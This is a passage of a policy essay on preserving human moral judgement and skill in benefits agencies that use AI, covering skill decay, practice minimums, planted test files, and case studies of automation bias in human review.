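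The study by Gastil and colleagues was meant to answer those doubts, and it provides some evidence that one civic activity leads to another. But jury service increased voting only among infrequent voters on criminal juries. It made no difference for people who already voted regularly, or for jurors in civil trials, which are often more technical and usually don't require a unanimous verdict. A benefits appeal may have more in common with a civil trial than with a murder case. Voting more often also doesn't necessarily mean that a person's judgment has improved.

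The philosopher Jason Brennan is much more pessimistic about political deliberation. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Deliberative Democracy* (2016), he argues that Mill was wrong and that deliberation tends to "corrupt and stultify us" by making people more biased and quarrelsome. He adds that even a finding that deliberation has no effect should count against it.

There is more research on citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public meets to discuss an issue, and the results are mixed. According to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, people who deliberated for a weekend voted differently from a control group about a year later. *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* reports, based on surveys before and after a Finnish event, that participants became more confident that they could understand and influence local politics.

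An Austrian assembly in 2024 was a more demanding test because its members controlled real money. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn put up 25 million euros, and fifty residents met over six weekends to decide how to give it away. A legally binding trust guaranteed their decision would take effect. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared the members with volunteers who had not been selected. Among those volunteers, 14 percent knew roughly how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1 percent own, and membership raised this share by about 31 percentage points. Members also came closer to agreement on how to tax wealth.

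Disslbacher and colleagues report no measurable gain in members' political engagement or in their confidence that they could take part in politics and have an effect. The main comparison shows small declines in both, though it includes fewer than forty members. They suggest that a private assembly without ties to political institutions gives people little to do afterwards, and they cite better results from assemblies with a formal mandate. In this case, real control over a decision didn't produce the wider civic effects that Mill hoped for. The study didn't test whether members became better at weighing competing claims, which they spent six weekends doing.

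About 14 percent of the 10,000 people invited signed up, and those who did were already more politically engaged than the general public. A panel of volunteers therefore gives practice mostly to people who already have some. Compulsory service, as on a jury, would reach others. But Mansbridge, in *Practice–Thought–Practice*, describes what the philosopher Arnold Kaufman called the paradox of participatory democracy: people learn to govern themselves by doing it, but those who have never done it may not be able to make it work. One response she gives is the example of Chicago's schools, where local people made decisions while a higher body monitored quality and passed on good ideas. A citizens' panel on benefits would similarly need somebody to prepare the files, explain the law and correct clear mistakes.

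It would also be expensive. The Austrian members received 1,200 euros each per weekend. At that rate, a panel of twelve that decided ten hardship claims in a weekend would cost 1,440 euros a claim in payments to members alone, which is more than many emergency grants are worth. Applicants might object to neighbours reading their bank statements. Panels make more sense for a few cases that raise a general question. Twelve people who spent a weekend on five anonymous funeral files could say whether such money should count as income, and their reasons could change the rule for everyone. Panels could spread moral competence more widely, but their members would get only one weekend of practice, so they couldn't replace officials who decide claims every day.

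### Using several AI systems

The Australian team also wanted variety among the AI systems, and suggested lowering the barriers for companies with new approaches. Variety can make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose three systems each decide 8 percent of claims wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, because at least two systems would have to be wrong about the same claim. If all three learned from the same past decisions, they may make the same mistakes, and then the vote would still be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

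Disagreement between systems can also help an agency find claims that deserve a person's attention. If two systems would pay and one would refuse, the file may contain something unusual. But officials who saw only these files would have the same problem as a tribunal that hears only appeals, and they would never see a claim that every system got wrong in the same way. The agency should send them a random sample of files and add some on which the systems disagree.

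Competing systems can't replace human practice, because people get no practice in deciding cases when machines decide them by vote. Variety among systems would create design and selection work, according to the Australian National University plan, but that work would occupy only a handful of people, who would need to have acquired the skill elsewhere. Suppose one system counts funeral contributions as income and another doesn't. A buyer who has never decided a claim will probably test both against the agency's past decisions and choose the one that matches them more often. If the agency has been wrongly refusing funeral claims for years, she will choose the system that continues to refuse them.

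## Setting how much practice people need and testing the result

An agency has to decide how many claims an official must handle to stay good at judging them, however it divides claims between people and software. Some dangerous occupations already have a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent unaided work that a person must do to stay qualified. These floors protect technical skills, so an agency that copied them for moral judgement would have to test whether they worked.

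### Reactor operators and pilots

In the United States, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe these rules and argue that the amount of practice required should be based on what people must be able to do once the automation is gone.

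People forget skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person had dropped to about the 8th percentile of scores at the end of training. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and accuracy faded faster than speed.

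Because 88 percent of those results came from laboratory studies, they may exaggerate the loss. A newer analysis of 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice, and half their gains in speed after 13 months. It covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery and flying. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, used nearly the same set of results and found that accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 on real-world ones. Even infrequent chances to perform a skill seemed to slow the decline, which gives some reason to hope that a modest minimum of practice will be enough.

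None of this research measured moral judgement, and it gives conflicting hints about how fast it might fade. Deciding a hardship claim is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so the older analysis suggests rapid loss. But it is also complex real-world work, which Tatel found people retain better. Even within medicine, skills fade at very different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at managing an emergency airway declines four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters holds up for a year. An agency therefore can't copy its minimum amount of practice from another profession and would have to measure its own staff.

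Pilots also show that people can do a job constantly and still be weak at part of it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew an arrival by hand from basic instruments, they strayed off course only once in 48 assignments, although they missed some of their assigned speeds and altitudes.

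The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 flew the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty instrument away from their assigned altitude even though the cockpit had other altimeters that worked.

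Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots they studied had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, perhaps because they had stopped following what the computer was doing or because they had always been less attentive. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total experience did, which suggests that the reassuring result about handling the aircraft is also incomplete.

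A requirement of three landings every 90 days gives a pilot little practice at working out where the aircraft is. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by counting closed files, because an official could meet the target with simple job-loss claims and never have to ask an applicant about an odd deposit. Practice also needs variety. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, and Casner and colleagues suspect this is because airline training repeats a few familiar failures.

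An agency also needs a record of who practiced what. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

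A reserve is the human capability an institution keeps beyond what its daily work needs, for use when a system fails or needs changing. Gan and Gan explain why an organisation that buys better software may sensibly let its reserve shrink.

In their model, staff and software both look for the same kind of error, which in a benefits office might be income that someone has counted twice. The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence from three sources: what an untrained person could see, what skilled staff add, and what the software adds. The model gives each source a number and combines them as follows:

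*chance of detection = Φ(√(baseline + skill + software) − 1.645)*

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a score into a probability. The 1.645 comes from letting checkers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound decisions. The baseline is 0.25, the best software in the example adds 16, and staff skill adds 0.48 in an organisation that has had this software for a long time. The total is 16.73. Its square root is 4.09, and subtracting 1.645 gives a score of 2.45, which means 99.3 percent of errors are caught. If the software fails, the total drops to 0.73 and the score to −0.79, and the staff catch 21.5 percent.

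The organisation holds so little skill because more of it would hardly help while the software works. Adding one unit of skill to the 0.48 would raise detection by about 0.2 percentage points with the best software, but by about 10 points with the weakest. Practice costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the best software stops paying for it. Its managers know that skill fades and count all the harm from errors, so they aren't being careless or short-sighted.

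| Software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with invented settings. Over a long run in which the software is out of action a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best software misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent, so the results aren't a case against good software. But the misses are concentrated in the periods when the software fails. An agency that minimises its average cost gives little weight to a rare bad month, so the people who need a decision that month get little protection.

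A detection floor, which requires the organisation to always have enough skilled staff to catch at least half of errors without the software, would protect them. It raises costs by about 15 percent with the best software and not at all with the other two. Gan and Gan also point out a cheaper measure for emergencies. If staff are allowed to wrongly flag 20 percent of sound decisions instead of 5 percent, the weakest reserve in the table catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start of a failure. In a benefits office, staff would then hold back many more refusals for a second look.

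The result depends on skill and software doing overlapping work. Better software could instead make skilled staff more useful, for example by showing them which applicants to phone, which would give the agency a reason to keep more of them. But the table also leaves out that claimants suffer much of the harm from a wrong refusal, which gives agencies a reason to underinvest in skill. In the simulation, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the middle software fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all the harm.

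Employees can also take their skill to another employer. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm that decides how much work to route through a person who is less productive than its AI. Giving the person more work lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails. If workers can leave and don't much care what a job teaches them, the firm invests less in their skill than it would if they had to stay. If they care a lot, firms compete for them by offering work that teaches more, and the firm may then invest more than it would if they had to stay.

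That competition favours people who are already nearly as good as the AI. A firm that wanted only a fallback would give the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. Singh and colleagues assume that firms can't outbid each other on pay, which fits public agencies with fixed salary scales. An agency worried about losing its best officials to law firms might therefore give them the interesting claims and leave recruits to watch the software. A minimum amount of practice for each person, and not only for the office as a whole, would prevent this.

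### How many people to keep in practice

Managers may prefer to promise that they will retrain staff if the software ever fails. Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why this promise can't replace a reserve. Suppose an institution needs a capability of 1, loses 10 percent of whatever it has each period, and starts training on the day of the failure. The training first helps four periods later, so the institution must get through four rounds of decisions with what it already has. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 in the second round, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 in the fourth round, it must start with an amount *K* that is still 1 after three losses:

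*K × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so K = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372*

Suppose a benefits agency wants 50 adjudicators who can decide hardship claims without software, and requires each of them to decide 25 claims unaided every quarter. Together they would decide 5,000 claims a year this way. An adjudicator who can decide 16 claims a week would spend about a week and a half of each quarter on them. If the software is more accurate than the adjudicators, the unaided decisions will contain more mistakes on average, which is a reason not to require more of them than necessary.

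If the agency must always have the equivalent of 50 competent adjudicators, and it faces the same losses and delay, it needs 50 ÷ 0.729, or about 69, when the software fails. They shrink to the equivalent of about 62, then 56, then 50. Keeping all 69 in practice takes 6,900 claims a year. The answer is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Loss per period | Periods before new training helps | Adjudicators needed at the start |
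|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 59 |
| 10% | 4 | 69 |
| 20% | 4 | 98 |
| 10% | 8 | 105 |

The agency may need fewer than 69 adjudicators. If five trainees are already due to qualify in each of the next three periods, 50 adjudicators are enough at the start, because the trainees replace the five the agency loses each period. Adjudicators will also decide claims all day once the software is off, which should maintain the skill of those who stay. Most of the loss would then come from people leaving, which the agency can estimate from its own turnover records. But if a third of the 69 have only ever met the minimum with easy claims, the agency has fewer competent adjudicators than its list shows.

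Nobody knows whether 25 claims a quarter is the right minimum. The agency could find out by randomly assigning adjudicators to decide 10, 25 or 50 unaided claims a quarter and testing them all after a year. If those who decided 25 do as well as those who decided 50, the lower number is enough. With 50 adjudicators, the agency could detect only a large difference, so several agencies might need to run the trial together. Adjudicators who fall below the minimum could return by deciding claims for a week beside a colleague who has kept up, an arrangement similar to the one for reactor operators.

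### Why skill may not come back

Gan and Gan treat skill as something that training adds and time removes. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) presents a model in which people can get stuck in an unskilled state. The model has two variables, each between 0 and 1. Competence, *c*, is how well someone would do without the tool, and reliance, *x*, is the share of steps they hand to it.

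*change in c = r(1 − x)(m − c) − μxc*

*change in x = βas(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x*

In the first equation, competence grows through the steps she does herself, up to a ceiling *m*, and shrinks with the steps she hands over. In the second, reliance grows when the tool is available (availability, *a*, ranges from 0 to 1) and she is tempted to use it. The temptation, *s*, is close to 0 when she is competent and rises sharply once her competence falls below one half. Reliance falls when the tool is unavailable, and falls a little even when it is available. The remaining letters are fixed rates.

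The equations form a loop, because people who can't do the work hand it over, which keeps them from learning to do it. With Krakauer's illustrative settings and an availability of 0.6, there are two stable outcomes. One person has a competence of 0.99 and hands over about 1 percent of the steps. Another, with the same access to the same tool, has a competence of 0.19 and hands over about 78 percent. Which outcome a person reaches depends on how competent they were at the start and how heavily they relied on the tool then.

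If availability rises above about 0.87, the competent outcome disappears and everyone becomes dependent. If an agency passes that point, discovers that its staff can no longer judge claims, and cuts availability back to 0.6, their competence recovers only to 0.19 because they still use the software whenever they can. The agency would have to cut availability below about 0.38 for their competence to recover fully.

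Even if the tool is taken away entirely, competence recovers only up to the ceiling *m*. Krakauer equates this ceiling with the tool's transparency, meaning how much of its working a person can reconstruct in her head. Transparency is high for a map and low for satellite navigation, so a driver who had relied on satellite navigation for years would have little to rebuild from. This part of the model fits an adjudicator poorly because she can also learn from colleagues, applicants and old tribunal rulings. It would fit better if the agency had given up all of those sources.

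The thresholds come from chosen settings. Krakauer grades the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. This evidence comes mainly from pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence, and then prefer the autopilot even more. The Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss. They may have escaped this trap, or it may not exist in their work. Krakauer proposes testing for two stable states directly by raising a tool's availability for a group of people, lowering it again, and seeing whether their competence returns at the same level of availability at which it fell.

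Based on the model, two easy precautions seem sensible. Recruits should learn to decide claims before they get the software, because people who start with no competence become dependent on it at much lower levels of availability. The agency should also switch the software off for claims that count toward the floor, rather than ask adjudicators not to use it. Adjudicators then can't choose to hand those claims over, which is the choice that drives the loop.

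### Testing whether the practice works

An adjudicator could meet the practice minimum every quarter and still judge badly. The agency can check for this by planting files with known flaws among the ones she decides. A planted file might contain a payslip from someone else with the applicant's name, or a transfer between the applicant's own accounts that the draft decision counts as income. The agency also has to include sound files, because someone who objects to everything will catch every flaw.

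Gan and Gan score both kinds of mistake with sensitivity (*d′*), a measure from signal detection theory. It converts the share of flawed files an adjudicator flags and the share of sound files she flags into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. An adjudicator who flags half the flawed files and 5 percent of the sound ones scores 1.645. One who flags 90 percent of the flawed files and 75 percent of the sound ones catches more errors, but she scores only about 0.6 because she is much worse at telling sound decisions from flawed ones.

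Small tests measure an individual's skill imprecisely. If an adjudicator catches seven flaws out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 flawed and 100 sound files, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25. The agency should therefore use planted files mainly to track the whole office over time, and should not disqualify anyone over one poor result. It will also have to keep inventing new flaws, because adjudicators talk to each other and a planted file tests only for problems that somebody thought to plant.

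The adjudicator should decide some files with the software and similar ones without it, because a good overall score could hide a weak ability to decide unaided. She should also write her reasons for the unaided decisions without a chatbot, which could produce a persuasive justification for either result.

A colleague can test those reasons by reading them with the outcome removed and predicting what the adjudicator decided. If the adjudicator wrote only that she considered all the circumstances, the colleague will have to guess. A stricter test is to give the colleague a second file that differs in one fact and ask what the same reasons imply for it. Reasons that give no guidance on the second file will not help the next applicant. Neither test shows that the reasons are good, because a cruel rule can be clear enough to pass both.

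Agreement between adjudicators is easy to measure but can be misleading. Two adjudicators who each approve 80 percent of claims at random would still agree 68 percent of the time, so actual agreement of 80 percent is only 12 points better than chance out of a possible 32. Low agreement may mean that one of them has lost skill or that the rule leaves room for honest disagreement, while high agreement may mean that both learned the same bad habit. A sudden change in agreement is more informative than its level and should prompt someone to read the files.

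### Existing tests of moral competence

Psychologists already have tests of moral reasoning that an agency might hope to buy. The best-known ones are based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, to following the rules of one's group, to applying general principles such as rights.

James Rest's Defining Issues Test, from the 1970s, presents short stories such as that of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. For each story, people rate twelve considerations and rank the four most important, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of points given to considerations that appeal to principle. The test is quick to mark and includes some meaningless but impressive-sounding items to catch people who choose by tone. But it supplies the considerations, so an official who would never have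 asked about a funeral may well recognise it as important when she sees it on a list. The test also records what kind of consideration people prefer, not how well they apply it to a case, and critics have long argued that scores partly reflect political outlook.

The German psychologist Georg Lind designed the Moral Competence Test to measure the quality of people's judgement separately from their opinions. It has two dilemmas, one about workers who break into an office to find evidence that their employer is spying on them, and one about a doctor who ends the life of a dying patient at her request. People say what they think of each act, then rate six arguments for it and six against. The score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the variation in their ratings explained by the moral level of the arguments.

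A simplified version has four arguments, a good one and a weak one for each side. Someone who supports the workers scores 0 if she gives +3 to both arguments for them and −3 to both arguments against them, because her ratings depend only on which side an argument supports. She scores 100 if she gives +3 to both good arguments and −3 to both weak ones. She scores 50 if she gives +4 to the good argument for the workers, −4 to the weak argument against them and 0 to the other two, because quality and side then influence her ratings equally.

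An adjudicator has to recognise a good argument for the other side whenever she reads an appeal. But Lind's test also supplies the arguments, and it takes its standard of quality from Kohlberg's stages, which many psychologists and philosophers dispute. It has only two dilemmas, so people who take it every year will remember them. Neither test requires anyone to question an applicant, settle a case or write a reason that the losing side could answer. An agency could use the tests to compare large groups, but a high score on either wouldn't show that someone is ready to decide claims.

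### Noticing what matters

Both tests begin after somebody has picked out the moral problem. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study from Lazar's lab at the Australian National University, argues that starting there skips a crucial part of moral competence. It divides the skill into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why each one matters, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information is needed.

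Researchers gave two sets of twelve short cases to people and to six language models, then had nearly 600 raters for each set compare the answers in pairs. The first set came from earlier research, and the moral features of its cases stand out clearly. For the second, the researchers wrote new cases without morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. On the published cases, four of the six models did better than ordinary people at finding the relevant features, and none did worse. On the new cases, three did worse than people and none did better.

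The models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment matters here because changing the cases changed who looked competent. It can't show that the clutter alone made the difference, since the models may have been trained on the published cases. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers for each case, so the comparison was not with a typical person. Still, an agency that tests its adjudicators on half-page summaries could easily miss the weakness it should worry about most. It should test them on whole files, such as forty pages of bank statements with one line that matters, and leave them to find the line and ask about it.

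Kilov and colleagues also had professional philosophers answer the new cases, and the raters did not judge their answers better than ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps they do and raters without philosophical training can't recognize it. Either way, an agency shouldn't assume that an ethics degree qualifies someone to mark its tests.

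The raters didn't agree strongly with each other either. On average, about 73 percent of them sided with the majority about which answer was better. If eight or nine raters had picked answers by tossing coins, the larger group would still have averaged about 64 percent. The agreement was too strong to be luck, but it is a weak basis for ranking one adjudicator above another.

### Cases without an agreed answer

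Gan and Gan's method requires test files on which independent judges have already settled whether there is an error. Some mistakes in handling a hardship claim are as clear as a pilot misjudging his position by two miles. An adjudicator who overlooks a letter, counts a transfer twice or never asks what the deposits were for has gone wrong by anyone's standard. Planted files can test for these failures, which cover much of noticing and a little of weighing.

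They can't test whether 400 rand left over from a funeral and spent on food should count as income. If the agency marked adjudicators against a panel's answer, an adjudicator who was among the first to see that the rule was unjust would appear to be losing her skill. The arithmetic about reserves has the same problem. A loss of 10 percent a period has a clear meaning when capability is measured by how well people tell flawed files from sound ones, but nobody has shown that the ability to weigh a family's duties against a spending rule fades at any particular rate.

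More landings are unlikely to make a pilot worse at landing, but Zacka's account of front-line workers suggests that an official who decides too many claims may stop caring about any of them. An agency that requires officials to make a minimum number of moral decisions should probably also limit how many they make each day.

It could then give its tests two parts. The first would contain only flaws that claimants' representatives and senior officials both accept as flaws, and an adjudicator would have to pass it to keep deciding claims alone. In the second, she would decide contested files and defend her decisions to colleagues who had decided otherwise. They would assess her reasoning rather than the outcome, by checking whether she could state the best argument against her decision and say which fact, if different, would change her mind. If she couldn't, she would decide her next few contested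 claims with one of those colleagues.

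## Keeping human review from becoming approval of the machine's answer

An official who has kept in practice can still fall out of it if her daily work is checking the software's answers. Suppose the software refuses the funeral applicant and sends the file to her for approval. The refusal is at the top of the screen, with the deposits highlighted, and she has sixty files to finish today. Agreeing takes one click, but to disagree she has to write a justification, perhaps get a supervisor's signature, and answer for the decision if the applicant turns out to have hidden wages. If she agrees and the refusal is wrong, people will probably blame the system. Even if she is conscientious, by mid-afternoon she may only be asking whether each refusal looks odd. She then gets almost no practice at working out what matters in a file, weighing it or giving a reason.

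### Green's critique

Many governments rely on this kind of review to make automated decisions acceptable. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone click to approve the machine's decision. Fourteen stress that staff may use their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

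Green concludes that most research suggests people can't do what these policies require of them. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices got worse when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, readable explanation.

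Green also argues that review policies protect the agency leaders and companies behind a system by letting them blame the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its operators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval before it starts using the algorithm.

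Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, where human reviewers check a system that usually predicts better than they do. Reviewers might still notice something the system leaves out, such as a funeral. Green doubts even this, because people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other factors. Green thinks an agency should fix software that omits something essential, or stop using it.

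Later research found a problem that more time and authority wouldn't solve. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that was not. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

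### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres used 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. People in the third group, many with serious difficulties such as illness or addiction, could in practice get very little. Clerks could accept the software's result without giving a reason, but they had to justify changing it.

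Clerks rarely changed the computer's results, mostly because they lacked time but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. It cites early statistics in which clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share below 4 percent. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

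These figures understate how much clerks used their own judgement, because some adjusted the answers they typed in until the software produced the group they wanted. A clerk who did this had thought about the person in front of her, but she recorded no reason that a colleague could learn from or an auditor could check. She was also working against a formula that the ministry had tuned to put about 60 percent of people in the middle group, whatever they needed.

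In many offices, the computer effectively decided, while in others its result was one part of a wider assessment. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) concludes in *How Context Matters* that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how well frontline staff oversee a system. This is more encouraging than if oversight depended only on the limits of human attention, because an agency can change its rules and its managers' behaviour.

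### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored most reports from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm or intervention. It flagged as "mandatory" the reports with the highest risk of a child's removal from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

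A technical fault then caused the software to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the workers had apparently noticed real problems.

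The workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and they still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. The study used past records from ordinary work, so it can't establish why the workers did so well. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers had heard the call, could look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the score existed. They wonder whether people who join later will do as well. If those people don't, the county's good results depended on a skill that its software may stop people from acquiring. The study tested whether workers could recognise danger, which is only part of the moral judgement involved in deciding whether to send an investigator to a family's home.

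### Medicare's WISeR programme

In American health insurance, people dispute whether the required human review is a real review. In one lawsuit over a private insurer's authorisation software, the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90 percent of its denials were overturned on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. As in Michigan, that figure covers only people who appealed.

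In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, began a six-year pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Doctors request approval in advance for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), promises that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*).

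CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from denied requests, but says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. They show that a company earns nothing from a denial reversed on appeal, but that low quality scores cut its payment rate by only 5 to 10 percent. A denial that would normally earn a company $200 would still earn it $180 after a 10 percent cut.

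The records also show two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If clinicians had spent fifteen minutes on each denial, the work would have taken 5,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for the quarter. At one minute each, a single clinician could have signed them all in under nine weeks. CMS could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many clinicians signed the denials and how long they had each file open.

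In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after human review, according to Healthcare Dive, which attributes the figures to the EFF's lawsuit and a Washington Post article. Human reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, which suggests that people do disagree with the first answer when they look properly. It is also unclear who reviewed those requests the first time, since a clinician is supposed to determine every denial. But doctors may have added missing paperwork before the later review, so the later approvals don't prove that the first answers were wrong.

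CMS has reasons to want some check. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 treatments, rose by nearly 700 percent in two years, and that the official in charge of the pilot says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. In the pilot's first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and use of the other listed services fell by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, who led that research, said in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) that it can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* are right that clinicians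 with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI.

Even conscientious clinicians get narrow practice here. CMS requires a clinician's decision only for denials, which sensibly protects patients. But a clinician who sees only requests that software would refuse learns little about ordinary ones, just as a tribunal member who hears only appeals learns little about ordinary cases.

### Software that structures the reasoning

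Software can also narrow an official's reasoning without recommending any answer. Examiners who make the first decision on American disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. It takes them through a five-step legal test with screens and required fields, then produces the official explanation that judges read if the claimant appeals.

The examiner decides the claim, but the data scientist Eli Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that the tool determines the order in which she considers evidence, the options she sees at each stage and the form her explanation takes. If the screens have no place for a legitimate line of reasoning, it won't appear in her explanation, and a court can't tell whether she rejected it or never had the chance to use it. Without amending the regulation, the agency once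 updated the tool so that examiners could no longer use a particular rule to settle a claim.

The agency said that change prevented inadvertent use of the rule, so it may have prevented mistakes. Required fields can also make a tired examiner look at medical evidence she would otherwise have skipped. Talbert's article is an opinion piece and gives no example of a claimant who lost because of eCAT's design. The effect is clearer in its other example, in which US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations their risk assessment tool could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of people released.

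A benefits agency could do something similar by accident. If its form lets an official classify a deposit only as wages, a gift or another benefit, she will pick the closest option for the funeral money, and the file will look as if she had fully considered the matter. The agency could add a "none of these" option with space to explain. To use it, an official would at least have to notice what the form left out, and the agency could send her explanation to whoever designs the form.

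### Remedies and how well they work

Most of the proposed remedies make agreeing with the machine take as much thought as disagreeing, or make disagreeing less risky. Few have been properly tested outside the laboratory.

| Remedy | Laboratory evidence | Field evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a human judgement first | Improved joint decisions in some experiments | No trial known | Staff enter a token answer |
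| Hide some recommendations | Little on lasting skill | Trials with bail judges, which measured decisions and not skill | More errors where software is better |
| Require reasons for agreeing too | Indirect: being accountable reduced automation bias | No trial known | Staff paste stock phrases |
| Set minimum times and caseloads | Time pressure can increase reliance on the system | Reports of overwork in Poland, no trial known | Staff wait out the clock |
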